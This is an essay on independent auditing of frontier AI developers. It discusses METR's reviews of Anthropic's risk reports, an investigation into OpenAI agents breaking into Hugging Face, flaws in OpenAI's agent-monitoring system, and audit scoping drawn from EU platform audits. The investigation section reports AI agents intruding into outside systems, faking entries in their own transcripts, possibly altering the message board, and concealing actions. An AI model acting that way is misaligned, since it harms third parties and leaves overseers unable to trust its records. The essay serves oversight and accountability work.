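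Neither company appears to have published a report from such a review. METR's *Updates*, which runs to November 2026, lists several reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk but none of its procedural compliance. Another firm could have done that work, and a company can commission a review without releasing the result. So an outsider can't tell whether the reviews took place or, if they did, whether they found problems.

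### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since October 2025, METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In each, the reviewers started from an argument the company had written and judged how well the evidence supported it.

The first review, METR (2025), covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning harm from a model that secretly works against the people using it. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, and supplied more evidence in writing and in conversation when METR asked for it. Having both versions allowed METR to judge the redactions, which it found justified on balance.

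METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public text, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

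Anthropic was still revising the Opus 4.6 report during the review. METR (2026) therefore reviewed versions from February 11 and March 3, and promised a further review if the final public text changed in a way that affected its opinions. Without that promise, readers of the final text could not have known whether METR's opinion applied to it.

In May 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development, the danger that AI systems take over much of the work of building better AI. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A compliance reviewer might have passed the section, because a weak argument can satisfy a rule that requires the company to publish one.

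Access has not grown steadily. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". If Anthropic staff had copied a test score wrongly into that version, the reviewers would have had no raw results to check it against. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after its feedback but did not alter their conclusions.

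SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, has published a pilot review of the previous risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. These reviews seem to be voluntary. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

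### A disagreement about a threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, contains the most important disagreement for an auditor. METR had read a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

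A company can be right about the overall risk but wrong about whether its models have crossed a threshold. The threshold may matter more in a compliance review, because a developer's framework can impose duties once it is crossed, whatever the developer thinks of the risk. METR did not conclude that the models had crossed the threshold, so an auditor who investigated no further would rate Anthropic's position undetermined rather than false.

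An auditor would also have to know which wording of the threshold was in force on July 15, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the policy changes since the previous risk report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at the company. Anthropic gave the reviewers test scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing, and interviews with researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

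Readers can check little of METR's review. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

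Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a public statement quoted by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers speed up and add to the danger. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

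His argument for secrecy is reasonable for the details of how Anthropic trains its models. It would justify far less secrecy in an ordinary compliance review, since learning that a board received its quarterly update late wouldn't speed up a rival's research. Thresholds for automated research are harder to handle, because the evidence that decides whether a company must act may also be evidence that could help its competitors.

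### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let outsiders examine its records of the attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26.

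The investigators did not check OpenAI's public account of the incident. They had not seen the company's report before publication, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded confirming its claims. The agreement also excluded assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company had investigated properly or planned adequate fixes.

They instead agreed to answer seven questions about the models. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the models were taking had contributed to their behavior.

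OpenAI gave the investigators two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board the models had used to communicate, with about 1.2 million entries. The other was a set of transcripts recording the actions and unedited reasoning of individual agents, each a separate running copy of a model. This set eventually reached about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

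The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could have missed agents that used the message board without taking an obvious part in the attack. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the board and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators then substantially revised their report.

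They also tested the larger set for gaps by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

The investigators had to take OpenAI's word on other points. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI chose June 26 as the start of the review period because, it said, a model had first gained administrator access to a key system that day. The investigators could not check this under the agreed scope. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted.

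The records were not fully reliable. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked. The fakes that investigators found were small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out more convincing ones. OpenAI also copied the message board only after agents had gained administrator access to the servers that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.

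Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also produced 122 of the transcripts under review. The investigators report that they took some time to catch errors the agents made, and they expect that others remain. If a finding were disputed, an auditor would want a person to have read the underlying passage.

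OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a broad description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR disclosed that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

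The investigation was much narrower than the one METR had called for in July, which would also trace misbehavior to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that such an investigation could take weeks or months. The closest thing to an outside check of OpenAI's account came from advisers it hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI's technical report says they helped "validate key findings".

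### Trial arrangements before September

Two other projects in 2026 used different terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information with the reviewers. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymize their information, and METR disclosed these changes only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR considered these terms better than earlier ones, but acknowledged that the project was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

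From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that stayed there.

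OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The company told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its safeguards for live systems, but they had not verified the fixes. If OpenAI repeated that claim in a system card, an auditor could not cite the evaluators' work as evidence for it.

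### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was also interested, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI has since made an agreement with four outside evaluators, including Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

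Anthropic explained its approach on October 15, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

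| Tier | What evaluators may examine | What they may publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined subject | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Similar to the second tier | METR |

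Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The exclusion of architecture is the least serious, because a reviewer could check most test scores without it. But a reviewer would probably need logs of customer requests to confirm that a safety filter covers all customer traffic. And if a company investigated an incident through its lawyers, privilege might keep the reviewer from seeing the findings.

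Anthropic says it can require narrowly defined redactions in what METR publishes but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These terms are better than those in the trial at OpenAI, and may partly reflect hard bargaining. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

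METR's two November reports on Anthropic came from work that began earlier, under a separate arrangement, so they do not show how well the new terms work.

### Independence and bargaining power

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio's testing of OpenAI's Astra model supports his claim. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days for testing before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

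Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. But even under the Illinois act, a developer will choose and hire its own auditor.

Money can also compromise a reviewer. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Anthropic did not respond to NPR, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address the possible conflict. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how much its other work with Anthropic is worth to it, and an auditor in its position should disclose that amount.

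METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments, and in August it announced $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, worth about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation. METR has acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the developers. Losing access would probably be a greater threat to METR than losing money.

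Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to share their outlook. In Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, pictured auditors going for Friday drinks with the people they were supposed to criticize. METR disputed Anthropic's position on the threshold three weeks after the company announced METR's employee-like access. This is mildly reassuring, but friendships take longer than three weeks to affect someone's judgment.

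Chiodo also objected to letting the company redact anything. Amodei had said that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable, but Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". METR's right to challenge redactions, announced a month later, partly addresses both critics' concerns. If Anthropic removed an embarrassing test result and called it a trade secret, METR could say publicly that it disagreed with the redaction but could not reveal the result.

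Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that giving them a million documents achieves as little as giving them none. At OpenAI, the investigators needed to know how the company had assembled the transcripts to judge what might be missing, and they learned this partly from its researchers. METR has since asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, with no manager present.

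## Who decides where the audit stops, and how does a reader find out?

A careful audit can still cover only part of what a developer did. Before the work starts, someone has to decide which months, models and model versions the audit covers, and whether it includes models that the company uses only internally. They also have to decide which risks and affiliated companies it covers, and which version of the safety framework applied on each date. The Illinois act settles only some of these questions. For example, it limits the framework to catastrophic risk but sets no audit period.

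### A worked year

This developer and its models are invented. In 2028:

- On February 8, it releases a model called Alder, with a system card that reports tests from November 2027.
- On April 1, its researchers start using Cedar, which the company never releases. It sends the state summaries of its internal-use risk assessments in July, October and the following January.
- On May 20, an unreleased model called Birch scores 55 percent on the company's biological-weapons test.
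- On June 15, version 2 of the safety framework replaces version 1.
- On August 14, the developer gives Alder a tool for running programs. It announces the tool in a blog post but leaves the system card unchanged.
- On October 3, it releases Birch with a system card.

Throughout the year, a subsidiary sells Alder to drug companies with a looser biological filter, which it describes on its own website.

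A developer could defend a narrow choice on each boundary, and each one removes something from the audit.

| Boundary | Narrow choice | What the auditor would not examine |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to June | Birch's system card; the August blog post; nearly all conduct under version 2 |
| Models | The newest release, Birch | Alder's system card and the August blog post |
| Versions | Each model as first released | The August change to Alder and the post about it |
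| Internal use | Released models only | Cedar's risk assessments and the summaries sent to the state |
| Risks | Biological weapons only | The cyberattack and loss-of-control parts of both system cards |
| Affiliates | The parent company only | The subsidiary's website, contracts and filter settings |
| Framework | Version 2 only | Version 1 and any duty that arose under it |

An audit of calendar year 2028 covers both releases, but the auditor needs older files to check the scores in Alder's card, which come from November 2027. The audit period should determine which claims and duties the auditor judges, and the auditor should be free to use evidence of any date. The company's last summary about Cedar describes conduct in 2028 but is sent in January 2029, so either this audit or the next one has to cover it.

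The framework change is harder to handle. Suppose version 1 requires the company to move a model's weights to stricter security within 14 days of a score of 50 percent or more on the biological test, and version 2 raises the threshold to 60 percent. Birch scored 55 percent on May 20 and the company never moved its weights, so it missed a deadline on June 3. An auditor who applied version 2 to the whole year would find nothing wrong, while one who applied version 1 throughout would also fault the company for releasing Birch in October without security that the framework no longer required. The fair approach is to judge each act by the version in force that day, so the auditor needs both texts and the exact date of the change.

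Leaving Cedar out of the audit would hide the most from outsiders, since the company publishes no system card for it and the state's summaries are confidential. Leaving out the subsidiary could lead the auditor to accept a false claim as true. For example, if the developer writes in Alder's card that every request passes through its full biological filter, that may be accurate for its own service but wrong for the drug companies. Illinois places the audit duty on the developer, which might argue that the duty doesn't cover a subsidiary's website.

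The choice of which risks to audit can exclude whole chapters of a system card. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and harms that emerge from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. When they checked these categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, the only incidents that did not fit involved other kinds of AI or did not cause very significant harm. By their reading, the California and New York laws only partly cover misuse and unintended behavior, and leave out emotional dependence and similar harms. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk is about as narrow. If Alder's card had a misleading chapter on emotional dependence, an Illinois auditor could properly ignore it, but readers would need to know that the auditor had not examined that chapter.

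### Who draws the boundaries

The developer currently tends to have the most say in where an audit stops. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments are generally done under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that developers can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication. A developer has legitimate reasons to keep the scope small, because each additional system takes staff time and exposes more secrets. It also benefits from leaving out whatever it expects to go badly, and an outsider can't tell which reason decided the scope. For instance, OpenAI's agreement with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack excluded any check of the company's own claims.

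An auditor who controls the scope can follow the evidence. Brundage and colleagues favor this because a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. But auditors' own interests can also affect the scope. A wider audit earns a higher fee, while each additional conclusion gives a client something else to sue over or a regulator something else to contradict. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors, who have far less capital than developers, may turn down work on the riskiest systems for fear of liability. A client that dislikes a wide scope can also hire a different auditor the next year.

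If a professional standard fixed the scope, developers would find it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor, and readers could compare one company's audit with another's. The standard's value would depend heavily on who writes it, because an association of audit firms has reason to protect its members from lawsuits. Standards also become outdated quickly in this field, because they often take years to update while AI capabilities can change within months.

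A legislature or regulator can set a minimum scope for the audit that no contract can reduce. The company then has a reason to do only what the law lists, and the auditor and client still have to interpret any broad wording in the law.

The best arrangement is probably for the law to set the minimum scope, the auditor to choose the methods and be free to widen the scope, and the contract to cover practical matters such as dates and contacts. The EU has tried something close to this for online platforms.

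### The EU's platform audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules.

The auditor must assess every obligation the act places on the company and any commitments the company has made under the act's codes of conduct. The contract must list all of these, and the auditor attaches it to the report. Each audit period begins where the last one ended. If the company broke a rule for only part of the period, the auditor must still record it. Under a rule like this, the auditor would record the invented developer's missed June deadline even though the developer changed its framework twelve days later.

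The auditor sets the materiality threshold before testing anything. The regulation defines it as the point beyond which errors or deviations, alone or together, "would reasonably affect the audit findings, conclusions and opinions". The auditor may express it in words or numbers, and the report must state it and describe any later change of method. An auditor of an AI developer could do the same. It might treat any false statement about crossing a danger threshold as material, but treat a claim to filter "every request" as acceptable if the filter missed fewer than one request in 10,000. This rule would be useful under the Illinois act, which does not define "material".

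The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion on the company's legal obligations negative. Where the law requires a company to report something publicly, the auditor must also assess whether the information is free from material errors or omissions that might make it misleading. Nothing in the Illinois act instructs auditors as explicitly to test public documents. Companies must publish the audit report three months after the audit is complete, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

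Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that 18 of the 19 companies audited in 2024 received at least one negative conclusion, Wikipedia being the exception. In 2025, 19 of 23 received negative opinions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* found that content moderation drew the most. (KPMG audits some of these platforms itself.) With a rule this strict, the overall opinion is the same for a company with one small lapse and a company with twenty serious ones, so readers have to go through the conclusions one by one.

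Critics object mainly to how auditors handled the duties that call for judgment. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and public health, which makes them the nearest equivalent to an AI safety framework. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-year reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had documented a process. For example, platforms must assess systemic risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out these assessments, but did not say whether the company should have carried one out for a particular launch.

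Auditors also let companies define the test. Holznagel reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY, when auditing Facebook, copied the legal text as its criteria and added the company's own definitions where it had them. For one purpose, Facebook had defined "timely" as within 72 hours. Holznagel argues that an auditor working this way tests compliance with the company's interpretation of the law, not with the law itself. But the regulation supports EY more than this criticism allows. It tells auditors to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks, and to answer "positive with comments" if the company met a benchmark they think is poor. An AI audit has the same built-in weakness, because the developer writes the framework.

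The largest gaps appeared where the European Commission was already investigating. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. EY reasoned that the Commission might hold contrary evidence EY had not seen, although it also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. An industry group to which both firms belong, the European Contact Group, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert thinks the firms were really worried about liability. The regulation allows an auditor to reach no conclusion if it explains why, but doesn't mention investigations as a reason, and Holznagel sees no legal basis for the practice. If AI auditors adopted it, they would leave a disputed system card out of the audit while a state was investigating it, which is when readers would most want an independent opinion. An auditor could instead report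 what it found and add that officials may know more.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, did reach conclusions on matters under investigation, and it was the only auditor to give negative ones on systemic risk. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those articles and hired BDO for the second year. BDO followed the industry guidance and reached no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. The switch does not prove that X was shopping for a milder audit, because the law does not require a company to keep its auditor and changing firms can protect independence. But it shows how easily a company could choose an audit's scope by choosing its auditor, even when the law has fixed the list of duties.

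In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the audit reports for 19 platforms and search engines and found significant challenges in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices. According to Albert, researchers have consistently struggled to work out which methods and evidence the auditors used.

Still, the disclosure rules made much of this criticism possible. Because EY had to attach its contract, Holznagel could see that EY and Meta had agreed to exclude "opinions of legal interpretation". BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) on X begins with a section on scope, and its appendices cover test procedures, sampling and audit risk analysis. An Illinois report does not have to include the contract, so a similar clause between an AI developer and its auditor could stay private.

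### The company or the product?

A platform audit deals with one service at a time, but an AI developer may run dozens of models and variants. Brundage and colleagues argue that the auditor should therefore mainly assess the company as a whole. They describe four ways a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest.

One danger is that an audit examines only the flagship product. In the example year, Alder could pass every test while Cedar, which might have far wider permissions on the company's own computers, went unexamined. A system can also change while its model stays the same. The tool added to Alder in August did not alter the model's weights, but February's findings about what Alder could do might no longer hold.

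Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat window may still help when someone builds it into a program that breaks the task into many small steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a dangerous model low. A company may also protect its public service well but its internal systems badly, and a thief who stole Birch's weights would bypass every filter the auditor had tested. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

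To avoid these mistakes, the lead auditor would combine evidence about the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. For example, judging how far to trust a document requires knowing who wrote it and what pressure they were under.

Cost is the obvious objection. By the paper's estimates, an audit of company practices costs much more than an audit of a single system. It also needs specialists in biology, security, AI and governance, who may have to come from several firms. The paper allows individual audits to concentrate on particular areas, provided that together they cover everything. That saves money, but Cedar will go unexamined if three auditors each assume that another is looking at it.

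The objection about vagueness is harder to answer. An auditor can show that Birch's card contains a wrong score, but it is difficult to say what evidence would refute "the company manages its risks responsibly". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria, and they call for research into a standard way of combining the evidence into one picture of a company. Without such criteria, AI audits could repeat the EU's experience, where auditors fell back on checking paperwork for the broadest duties because those duties had no settled benchmarks.

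The argument for looking at the whole company is strongest when the auditor plans the work and weakest when it writes the conclusion. A practical compromise is to list every model, deployment and affiliate at the start, which should cost far less than testing them all, and then choose what to test according to risk. The auditor would reach conclusions about specific claims and duties, and would name everything on the list that it did not test. For the invented developer, the list would include Cedar and the subsidiary's version of Alder even if the budget covered detailed tests of only one.

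### What the report should disclose

The published report should tell readers where the audit stopped and why. Brundage and colleagues want a scope section that states which risks the auditor assessed, what it excluded, and whether it did so because it lacked resources, the item was irrelevant, or the company refused access. The auditor should also state the level of assurance and explain the reasoning behind each conclusion. If the public receives only a summary, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair. The Illinois act requires a description of "the nature of the information reviewed", which a developer and its auditor could satisfy with much less detail.

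An audit of public statements should also list the documents by title, version and date. Otherwise, if the developer replaced Alder's system card in November, nobody could tell which text the auditor had checked.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form with six fields for this kind of context. An evaluator could publish it separately or as part of a system card. They scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside groups, to see how much of this information was already public. A report scored 0 for a field if it gave no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

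| Field | What to report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope, purpose and type of evaluation, and when the results go out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedures and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Selection and payment of the auditors | 0.15 |
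| Review | Any independent review, ways to correct errors, a summary and definitions | 1.10 |

In all six fields of the form, auditors are also asked to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Reports did worst on assumptions, which eight of the 20 did not mention.

Readers would need most of the missing information to judge how far to trust a result. Only seven reports specified the evaluators' access and resources. Only three gave details of how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details mostly concerned the people hired to provide a human comparison score, not the core team. None stated the conditions under which its findings would expire. That omission matters for a model like Alder, which changed six months after release.

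The survey is small and its three-point scale is coarse. It also measures disclosure, not quality, so a report could earn full marks by admitting that nobody had reviewed it. But the gaps are too wide for the scoring to explain, and official guidance has done little to close them. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for disclosure of the evaluators' access and resources, and eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process.

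The form suits tests of models better than audits of companies, because its six fields do not specifically ask for the period, the framework version or the affiliates covered. An auditor could add them. A scope statement for the worked year might contain these entries:

- **Period:** January 1 to December 31, 2028, with earlier evidence where a claim made in 2028 depends on it.
- **Criteria:** Section 10 of the Illinois act; framework version 1 until June 14 and version 2 from June 15.
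- **Documents:** Alder system card of February 8; blog post of August 14; Birch system card of October 3; internal-use summaries sent in July and October. The January 2029 summary is left to the next audit.
- **Models:** Alder before and after the August change; Birch; Cedar.
- **Not examined:** the subsidiary's version of Alder, because the subsidiary refused access and gave no reason; Cedar's activity logs for April and May, which the company had deleted on its normal schedule.
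- **Assurance:** reasonable for scores, dates and approvals; limited for Cedar.
- **Expiry:** the findings on Alder lapse if the developer gives it another tool or loosens its filters.

The auditor then has to explain how each gap affects the conclusions. Because the logs were deleted, the auditor can't confirm how staff used Cedar in its first two months, so any claims about that use are undetermined. The deletion doesn't affect Birch's test scores. The subsidiary's refusal is more serious. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, since otherwise the company could benefit from hiding a bad record.

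FTI faced both kinds of problem at X. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but failed to produce it, and FTI counted this among the gaps in X's risk assessment. FTI reached no conclusion on whether X had met its duty to preserve the documents behind its risk assessments, because it could not verify that X had kept them or had ever created them. FTI could reasonably have been stricter, because when a rule requires a company to keep a document and make it available, failing to produce it is itself evidence of a breach.

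Some gaps are large enough to change the overall result. If the subsidiary handled a fifth of all requests to Alder, the auditor could not accept the claim that every request passes through the full filter. It would also have to consider whether it could still find that the developer had "substantially complied". Either way, it could report the missed June deadline for Birch's weights.
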